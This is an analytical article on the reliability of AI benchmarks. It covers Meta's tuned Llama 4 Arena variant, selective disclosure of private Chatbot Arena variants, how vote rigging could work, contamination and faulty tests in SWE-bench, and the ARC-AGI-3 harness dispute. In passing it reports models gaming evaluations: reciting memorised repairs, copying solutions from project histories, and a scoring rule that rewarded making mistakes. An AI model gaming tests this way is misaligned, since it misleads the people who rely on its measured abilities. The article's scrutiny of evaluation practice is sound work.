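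Faulty hosting plausibly explained some of the bad results. Lambert also suspected it was behind the strangest long-document scores. Small technical decisions could affect scores too. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's index from 36 to 43 when it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". But faulty hosting could not explain the gap between the Arena entry and the downloadable model, because Meta had tuned them differently.

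Outsiders have not proved that Meta trained on test questions. A developer can tune a special version of a model to please voters without knowing what they will ask.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more candid on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast a few weeks later. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He said the released version ranked lower because it didn't have this tuning. He thought many benchmarks were easy to game and pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "a great model", was not near the top of Chatbot Arena either.

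He was right that the ranking was weak, but this makes Meta's conduct look worse. If the company knew how easily it could produce a high score, it also knew that the score was poor evidence of the quality of the model it was promoting.

### LeCun's account

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. He said Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, he said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

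Suppose one version of a model scores 80 in a chat test and 60 in mathematics, while another scores 65 and 75. If the company publishes 80 for chat and 75 for mathematics, both results are genuine, but neither version achieved both. Customers will get either the better conversation or the better mathematics, and the published table doesn't show that they can't have both.

LeCun spoke of benchmarks in the plural, so Meta may have switched models for benchmarks other than Chatbot Arena. But in the published quotations he did not name the benchmarks or the versions, and he may simply have meant that Meta used one model for Chatbot Arena and another for everything else, which outsiders already knew. His account does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because switching models between tests is different from training on the test questions.

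LeCun was in a position to hear what had happened, but he had not led the work. He had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also had reasons to be critical, since he regarded large language models as a dead end on the road to superintelligence, was founding a company based on another approach, and resented how Meta had reorganised its research. His remarks are therefore best read as informed but second-hand. The part about different models is the most credible, because Meta's own announcement supports it for the Arena score.

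LeCun is the main source for what happened inside Meta afterwards. He said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". He also said that Zuckerberg had sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, that many people had left and that more would leave. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. Wang then ran a new laboratory for Meta's most advanced models.

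### The cost of being caught

Meta lost credibility as soon as its use of a special version was exposed. Three days after the release, Malik (2025) called the episode "classic Facebook 'smoke and mirrors'" in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* and connected it with older complaints about the company. Lambert thought Meta had dealt Llama's users a major slight by not releasing the model behind its main advertisement.

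The special version also did some damage because it was unpleasant to use. Lambert argued that its "juvenile" character was ruining the release's technical reputation, because this was the version people could most easily find and talk to. The style that won votes in short comparisons put off some of the developers Meta most wanted to impress. That would have happened even if everyone had known from the start which version they were using.

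Other losses came from problems with the quality and design of the models, which honest reporting of the Arena score would not have solved. Lambert noted that people who ran Llama at home needed smaller models than Meta was now offering, and that DeepSeek's licence was much less restrictive than Meta's. Meta had also promised a far larger model, Behemoth, and advertised early results for it. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

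It is therefore hard to know how much the exposure contributed to the upheaval at Meta. LeCun connected Zuckerberg's anger with the manipulated results. But Meta's managers had already been unhappy enough with Llama 4 to delay it, and a weak model from an expensive team would probably have led to changes anyway. If Llama 4 had been excellent, Meta might have faced only a few days of criticism. The exposure probably made the reorganisation harsher and made Zuckerberg lose trust in particular people, but the weak model seems to better explain why Meta hired a new leader and started again.

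Meta may have kept some of the credit for its ranking. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a newsletter article about the launch, reported that researchers had accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard. The article still called the model's second place an accomplishment that showed the growing power of open-weight models, although Meta had not released that model's weights.

### From Llama to Muse

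On the podcast, Zuckerberg said Meta would judge its models mainly by how they performed in its products, using both what users said they wanted and their "revealed preferences", meaning what they chose and did. This would make Meta less dependent on Chatbot Arena, but it could reward the same behaviour. People who vote for praise and enthusiasm on a public website may also prefer them in Meta's app, as OpenAI had just found with ChatGPT. Zuckerberg did not promise on the podcast that Meta would publish scores only for models people could use.

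Muse, the family of models that followed Llama, differed from it most clearly in access. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026, although it hoped to release future versions openly. People could use the model in Meta's app and on its website, but only selected partners could connect their software to it.

Keeping Muse Spark closed made Meta's claims harder to check. In 2025 anyone could download Maverick, give it the prompts from Chatbot Arena and compare the answers. When Muse Spark launched, outsiders could type questions into Meta's app but could not inspect the model or easily run thousands of prompts through it. They would have found it much harder to measure a gap like the one between the two Mavericks. Meta may have had ordinary commercial reasons for closing the model, since rivals such as OpenAI and Google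 also keep their best models to themselves.

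## Private testing on Chatbot Arena and the rules that followed

In the weeks before Meta launched Llama 4, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena, which are unreleased versions tested under concealed names. Visitors voted on them without knowing whose they were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the researchers argued that a few large companies were using such tests for selective disclosure, which means trying several versions and publishing only the best result. LMArena replied that any company could do the same and that the practice barely affected the scores. How far each side is right depends on how much of a winning score comes from luck, which disappears when people vote on the model again, rather than from a real ability to please voters.

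### How the researchers found the hidden models

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the developers the paper criticised and enters its own models on Chatbot Arena. They became suspicious in 2024, when the site seemed to show Cohere's Aya Expanse to visitors less often than closed models from larger companies. They asked LMArena about this in November and learned that some developers were testing several versions privately.

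The researchers gathered records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena appeared to remove private tests from the data it published, so they also collected 5,864 contests by running a script on the site between January and March 2025. The script asked both models, "Who are you? Respond with only your name and who trained you." LMArena throws out contests in which a model reveals its identity. As a further precaution, the script then asked a question both models would answer alike, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

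Models with names such as "kronus", "goose" and "unicorn-engine-1" replied that they were Llama, from Meta. On the main leaderboard, the researchers attributed 27 hidden models to Meta, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to any university. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. They dated Meta's 27 to March 2025, although their own records show two already in use in February.

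Asking a model who made it can give the wrong answer. LMArena's own experimental systems, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. The strength of the evidence also varies by model. "Kronus" named Meta 73 times, while two of the "unicorn" models did so only once each. But LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply, and it confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, "like we have helped many other model providers", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the NeurIPS website attributes the 27 to "one provider" without naming Meta.

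### Who received the data

Private testing also gives developers data. The site sends each visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can keep every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data involving that model. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

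"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated from each developer's share of contests that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%. It estimated that 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%, and another 41 models with fully open licences 8.9%.

Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the script's 100 contests on one day in February 2025, and one of Google's hidden models appeared in 52 of 152 on another day. The highest daily share for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference, because GPT-4.5 had just come out and a new model needs votes quickly.

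LMArena also stopped showing many older models. It listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 had almost disappeared from the contests. The share was modestly higher for open models (88 to 89%) than for closed ones (80%). The effect on individual scores could be larger, because the questions visitors ask change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was dropped early would have missed most of these prompts, and its score would reflect the older mix of questions.

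To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same length of time, each with a different share of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gains on Arena-style prompts came without gains in general knowledge.

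Part of the advantage may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The researchers showed that a company would have a good reason to train on its Arena data in this way, but they did not show that any large company had done so.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the models are identical. One roll of a die averages 3.5, but the better of two rolls averages about 4.5 and the best of ten about 5.8.

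Suppose that a company's variants have measured scores in a bell curve around some average, with standard deviation s. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant scores below x. The best of N variants scores below x only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^N. To find the typical best of ten, set F(x)^10 to one half. F(x) is then 0.933, and in a bell curve 93.3% of values lie below a point 1.5s above the average. That point is the median of the best score. The mean is slightly higher, at 1.54s, because the best variant occasionally scores far above the rest. In general:

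expected best − average = the integral of F(x) − F(x)^N over all x

Since F(x) is a fraction, raising it to a power makes it smaller, so the result is positive whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary. The best of 27 variants scores about 2.0s above the middle on average. If s is 10 points, a company gains about 15 points by picking the best of ten variants and 20 by picking the best of 27. Most of the gain comes from the first few tests, since picking the best of three already gains 8.5 points.

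The versions' scores differ partly by luck, so the winner would probably lose some of its advantage in a new round of voting. Even identical models get different voters, prompts and opponents, which gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points over 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The rest of the variation comes from real differences in how much voters like each version. If those differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, the total standard deviation is 10, because the squares add up (36 + 64 = 100). Real differences then account for 64% of the winner's advantage on average, so a company that picked the best of ten versions would keep about 10 of its 15 points on a retest.

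In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects Arena scores. They entered Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names, without telling LMArena that the two models were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

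Each of these scores had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore revealed nothing odd about the voting, but it does show that a company can gain several places by entering the same model twice. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by luck, though the researchers say the two scores were the extremes of those they obtained.

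### The claim of 100 points

The researchers put the gain from testing just ten variants at about 100 points in their summary of results. That figure came from a simulation in which they gave a family of models an average score of 1200 and chose how widely the individual models' scores varied. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on that choice.

For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above the average, s would have to be about 65 points. The best variant would then typically lead the worst by 200 points and win about 76% of the votes between them. Final candidates for the same product are unlikely to differ that much. The body of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which requires an s of about 27. That is more plausible, but the researchers could not see the scores of the companies' hidden models, so they had no measurement to base the figure on.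 They don't explain why the two figures differ, though the 100 may be left over from an earlier draft.

An appendix also estimates the gain with the approximation s√(2 ln N), which is accurate only when N is very large. For ten variants it gives 2.15s instead of 1.54s, an overestimate of about 40%. The argument that selection inflates scores is sound, but the paper overstates the size of the effect.

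### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed six claims. It had good grounds for disputing the 100-point figure, which it said came from an arbitrary choice of variance and was unrelated to real scores on the site. LMArena estimated that a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this advantage would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

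The researchers and LMArena largely agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. For 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, the researchers' shortcut gives a gain of 17.7 points and the exact calculation gives about 14, not far from LMArena's 11. They disagree mainly about variants that differ from one another. LMArena wrote that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

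The version voters like best is not always the best one for customers. Meta's special version of Maverick pleased voters with long, excited answers that many developers disliked. Singh and colleagues also point out that Arena's voters lean towards software developers, and that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many of the long documents businesses work with. Even if voters chose well, a company that entered 27 versions would have an advantage over an equally good competitor that entered one.

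LMArena objected that the identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, which the researchers had left out. The researchers have since added the margins. But the overlap supports the researchers' point as much as LMArena's, because a leaderboard still ranks one model above another when the difference is due to luck, and a company that hides its lower score benefits from that luck.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also rejected the claim that its policy was "unstated", since it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. Yet in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, so the existing one can't have been very clear.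 A company also benefits more from equal permission if it knows about it and has 27 versions to test. Cohere used private tests only after learning about them from LMArena.

LMArena responded to the charge of selective disclosure by saying it had always published results only for publicly available models. But the policy itself allows selective disclosure, because if a company tests ten versions and releases only the highest-scoring one, the other nine scores stay hidden. LMArena had also broken this policy weeks earlier, perhaps unwittingly, when it ranked a version of Maverick that nobody could download.

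The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. LMArena said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. The researchers now list open-weight models separately from those with fully open licences, and the two figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena's last objection was that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge, so it could not show what human voters would do. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own prompts, which could learn to score higher with the AI judge without appealing more to human voters. The experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like questions, but the size of the gain on the real leaderboard remains unknown.

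### What the rules now require

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a company could test at once, perhaps to three. If s is 10 points, a limit of three would reduce the gain from selection from 20 points to 8.5. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many variants a company had tested to find its best one.

LMArena did neither. In a mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it stated openly that developers could test multiple variants. It also promised to publish a list of retired models from 15 June and, from 1 July, all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce the scores. Later versions of the policy kept the list, but by September LMArena (2025) was committing only to release "a fraction of the data".

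The main new safeguard was the "preliminary" label, which LMArena introduced on 18 September 2025. It applies to any model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases, however many variants there were, and it stays until the site has "enough fresh votes", a number the policy does not specify. In its earlier reply to the researchers, LMArena had promised a narrower but more precise rule. It would mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and keep the mark until 2,000 new votes had come in.

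New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If a model gained 6 points by luck over 3,000 votes and the site then adds 3,000 new ones, about 3 of those points remain, or none if the site drops the old votes. But new votes don't remove an advantage gained by choosing the version that voters like most. The "preliminary" label may also come off too late to matter, because newspapers and investors notice a ranking on launch day, when the score is still preliminary.

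Arena tightened the rules on substitution further. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy dated 30 April 2026, lets a company receive a score shortly before it releases a model, provided it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks. The company must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept second place with a version it never released.

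The newest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these requirements. It omits a sentence from the earlier policies that let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions) for a public model on the site. If Arena has withdrawn that option, a company has one less way to make its entry chattier than its product.

The rules for private tests have changed much less. A company may still enter as many variants as the site can handle, and may withdraw one before its test is complete. Arena gives the company the results privately and then removes the model. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score, so a company that fears a bad result has good reason to test privately first. Private tests can also take up much of the voters' time, because the policy guarantees only that 20% of contests will be between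 two public models.

Arena has done more about the unequal treatment of public models. In September 2025, higher-scoring models were still more likely to appear in contests, but the current policy describes the chances as "typically uniform", with some adjustments. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the score calculation has also, since July 2025, given less weight to each contest involving a model that appears often, so that those contests don't dominate the scores.

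### Adjusting scores for style

Arena also tries to remove the effect of presentation from the scores, a method called style control, which LMSYS introduced in 2024. The ordinary formula predicts the share of votes only from the two models' scores. Style control adds a term for measurable differences between the two answers, such as their length and their use of headings, lists and bold text:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B + A's style advantage)/400))

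The program then looks for the combination of scores and style effects that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, which normally means a lead of 100 points. If the program estimates from votes across the whole site that the extra length of A's answers is worth 40 points, A's adjusted lead is 60. The formula then predicts that A would win about 59% of the votes if both models wrote answers of equal length.

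Arena has since used the same method on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests partway through. It noticed that voters favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. When it started counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the formula.

The method can't distinguish useful length from padding. If better models write longer answers because they explain more, the adjustment takes away some of the credit they deserve. The right correction also varies with the task. LMArena left its search leaderboard unadjusted in August 2025 because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

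A developer can get around the adjustment by pleasing voters in ways it does not measure. Meta's special version of Maverick still ranked fifth after the adjustment, probably helped by its emojis and enthusiastic tone. Agreement with the user is harder to measure than emojis or tone, since a program can count headings but can't easily tell whether a model agreed because the user was right. A company that tests 27 variants can release the one that wins without knowing which unmeasured quality voters liked.

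### Votes cast in bad faith

Votes can also be rigged. Singh and colleagues did not study this, but they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that a cheat with few resources could work out which model had written an answer and vote for that model every time. Other researchers have shown that various kinds of dishonest voting can raise a model's rank.

A dishonest company could raise its model's score with fairly few votes. If a model has won half of its 3,000 votes, roughly 180 extra wins would raise its score by 20 points. If the site shows the model in one contest out of ten, someone would have to go through about 1,800 contests to cast those votes, which a small team could do in a week. Singh and colleagues add that LMArena tells developers when a private test begins and which alias the model will have, which could help the company organise the voting.

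The site's early defences included a test to exclude bots and a limit on votes from each internet address. The researchers' script still collected contests over three months, though its votes didn't count. In July 2025 LMArena strengthened its filter for conversations where users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also improved its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In September it added a filter for users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently to all votes, with little effect on the rankings.

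These measures stop crude cheating, such as asking "What is your name?" before voting. They are less likely to stop a cheater who recognises a model by its style and votes honestly in most other contests. There is no public evidence that a major company has rigged votes. Rigging would be far more serious than testing 27 variants, which the rules allowed, and the company would have to trust every employee involved to keep quiet.

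### Arena's paying customers

The laboratories ranked on Arena's public leaderboard also pay Arena for private evaluations before release, according to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* by Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* reports that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models.

Arena has reasons to be both strict and lenient. Its private tests are valuable only while people trust the public ranking, so a proven case of favouritism could ruin the business. Sacra considers Arena more exposed to this risk than firms such as Surge AI, which use public benchmarks mainly to advertise other services. But the rule Singh and colleagues most wanted, full publication of private results, would make the tests less attractive to the companies that pay for them. A limit of three variants might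 also reduce Arena's sales if it charges by the test.

Nothing here suggests that a customer has bought a higher score. Visitors don't know which model they are voting for or who has paid, and Arena has published the program that calculates the scores. Customers buy the chance to learn what voters like before anyone else sees the result. Arena has kept this available under every version of its rules, and since 2025 it has tightened mainly the rules that place little burden on customers, such as those on releasing the same model they tested.

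### Whether developers still tune for votes

Private testing continues. Arena tells visitors that AI companies "test many variations to find the best one" before a release, and presents its hidden models as a way for the public to influence that choice. In December 2025, eight months after the Llama 4 dispute, Altman was still telling OpenAI's staff that the company should top Chatbot Arena.

Arena also lists many public versions of the same models. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it added five dated versions of a model called "amazon-nova-experimental-chat" to the main leaderboard. Four versions of Baidu's Ernie 5.0 appeared there within about ten weeks that winter. The companies may have been adjusting these models in response to the votes, but frequent updates are also normal in model development. Either way, each version's score is public, which is better than hiding the weaker ones.

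To tell whether a company is tuning for votes at the expense of quality, outsiders would need to see the results of its unpublished variants, or at least compare its models' Arena scores with their performance elsewhere. No case as clear as Meta's two Mavericks has emerged from 2026. The rule against substitution may have worked, or companies may now release the version that voters liked, which is honest but gives every customer a model chosen for its popularity.

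Arena has begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks, partly by what users do, such as downloading a file, trying again or correcting the model. Downloading a spreadsheet is better evidence that it was useful than voting for an answer because of how it looks, though a flattered user may also correct the model less often.

These measures also had loopholes. Agent Arena's original "steerability" score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so models could earn credit only by making mistakes, and making more gave them more chances to earn it. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to count every turn it could judge. Twelve days later, it corrected a similar fault in its score for command-line work, which had measured how quickly models recovered from errors and left out models that made none.

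## SWE-bench audits and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra

On Chatbot Arena, a wrong answer can win because it looks confident. Coding tests avoid this problem by running the model's program to check whether it works. But a coding score can still mislead if the checks are faulty or the model saw the answers during training. In February 2026, OpenAI reported both problems in SWE-bench Verified, the test whose scores developers routinely quoted when they launched a new model.

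Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a fault report or feature request that a programmer resolved in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report or request and the code as it stood before the programmer's change, then writes its own change. Tests that the model can't see check whether its change works and whether it has broken anything else, and the model gets credit only if the change passes them all. The original collection, from 2023, contained many unfair problems. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the collection, and kept 500.

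### Faulty tests

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, and described the audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%).

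In 49 cases the tests required details that the model had no way of knowing. One task was to make a program read a certain kind of annotation, and the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A model could write a working repair and fail because it gave the function a different name. In another 26 cases the tests checked work that was not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.

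The 82 faulty problems are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, which o3 could usually solve. Some of those may have the opposite fault, with tests so lax that a bad repair passes. If all 82 were impossible, no model could honestly score more than 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%.

A model that solves such problems therefore attracts suspicion. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software it was repairing, had added this setting around version 4.1. The model had remembered the real programmers' solution rather than working out what the tests required.

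### How testers look for contamination

OpenAI then also looked for contamination in other companies' models. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and real repair for each problem, and allowed it up to 15 turns to get the same material from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three tested models reproduced some of the material. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini supplied details of the description and the repair when given only a problem's reference number.

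Reproducing a solution is strong evidence that a model has seen it, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated. The projects' public code contains the repairs, so a developer that trains on public code can pick them up without using the test itself. Reproducing a solution also doesn't show how many points the model gained. OpenAI published examples rather than the share of problems each model could recite, so readers can't use the audit to compare the three companies. A model may also have benefited from seeing a solution it can't recite. As OpenAI points out, students who have seen an exam in advance will do better even if they haven't memorised the answers.

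Testers can also compare a model's scores on old and new problems. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports such a comparison for ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Because the models' training data might have included these vulnerabilities, OpenAI built another version from ones that had become known in the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%.

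Some of that fall may have happened because the newer vulnerabilities are harder, not because of memory. The same doubt applies to SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified that the data company Scale AI introduced in September 2025. The leading models scored considerably lower on it, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), but Scale had made the problems harder as well as less familiar. A useful control would be a model that finished training before the old problems appeared, because if it also does worse on the new ones, they are harder.

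Rewriting old problems, as researchers have done with school mathematics, keeps the difficulty closer to the original. But a model may still recognise a problem after a small change to the wording, and a larger change may make the problem harder. A developer can also train on many rewritten versions.

The remaining method is to keep the questions secret. This works poorly if the company being tested is involved in the test. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model had just scored slightly over 25% on it, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI, which compiled the problems, not to disclose the funding until the day it unveiled o3. Outsiders who read that the problems were "new and unpublished" therefore had no reason to ask whether OpenAI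 had seen any of them.

Secret questions can leak even without such an arrangement, because a tester has to send them to the company's computers to get answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a series of reasoning tests, acknowledges this risk for its "semi-private" tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the series, requires companies not to keep the questions and releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks. Public tasks are easier to train on, so a narrowing gap may mean that the hidden ones have leaked too.

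That check is fairly coarse. For outside submissions to ARC-AGI-3, the newest test, ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the scores on the public and hidden games. A system that scored 22% on the public games and 8% on the hidden ones would pass.

### OpenAI withdraws its support for SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It had found some contamination there, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. OpenAI retracted the recommendation five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

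An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the test. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers on each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed, because both reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

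The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score under OpenAI's figures would be 72.6% by one review's count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers' higher count. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second.

Lax tests explain some of these passes, because an incomplete repair can satisfy them. But lax tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault in only 9.4% of the tasks, about 69, so at least 36 passes need another explanation. A model, like a good programmer, can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. It might also remember the real repair or look it up. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according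 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports that it ran the test itself and reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its scores honestly, but it can't show that the test was sound, because anyone who repeats a faulty test will get the same faulty result.

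### Who benefits when a test loses its standing

A developer loses little by abandoning a test on which its rivals score just as well, because the score no longer helps sales. It may also gain a reputation for candour and turn attention to tests that suit it better. OpenAI's coding results for Astra include neither version of SWE-bench, so customers can't tell from them whether Astra would have led. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, which are harder to contaminate but also harder for outsiders to check. Eight rows of the Astra results are labelled "internal", and four of those give no rival's score.

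Self-interest is not a complete explanation. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits embarrassed it, and the first example of contamination it gave was its own model. It also used coding tests on which Astra trailed competitors. Astra came just behind Claude Fable 5 on both versions of the FrontierCode test, and it scored 67.0 to Claude Opus 5's 68.2 on Artificial Analysis's coding index.

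The timing of the audits still deserves some suspicion. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified when scores had almost stopped rising, and SWE-bench Pro when the best model had passed 80%. A developer has much less reason to look for faults in a test while its score is attracting customers. The faults can be real even if the decision to look for them was self-interested, so readers should judge the evidence. They can do this for SWE-bench Verified because the problems and repairs are public.

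### The dispute over memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out how each game works and what its goal is. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with human players, so finishing a game is not enough for a high score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game.

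To play the games, a model needs a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize gave every model the same plain harness because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of engineers who had prepared it for the games. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which supports ARC Prize's rule.

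OpenAI objected to the plain harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

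OpenAI changed two settings: it kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced the deletion of older material with "compaction", in which the model summarises that material before continuing. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so it argued that they better reflect what customers get.

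François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. He still ruled out harnesses made for the test, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them and the tester reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison was uneven because the models had used different harnesses and Sol's result came from the public games, while ARC Prize ranks models on hidden ones.

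### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize had already tested it on the hidden games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

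| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

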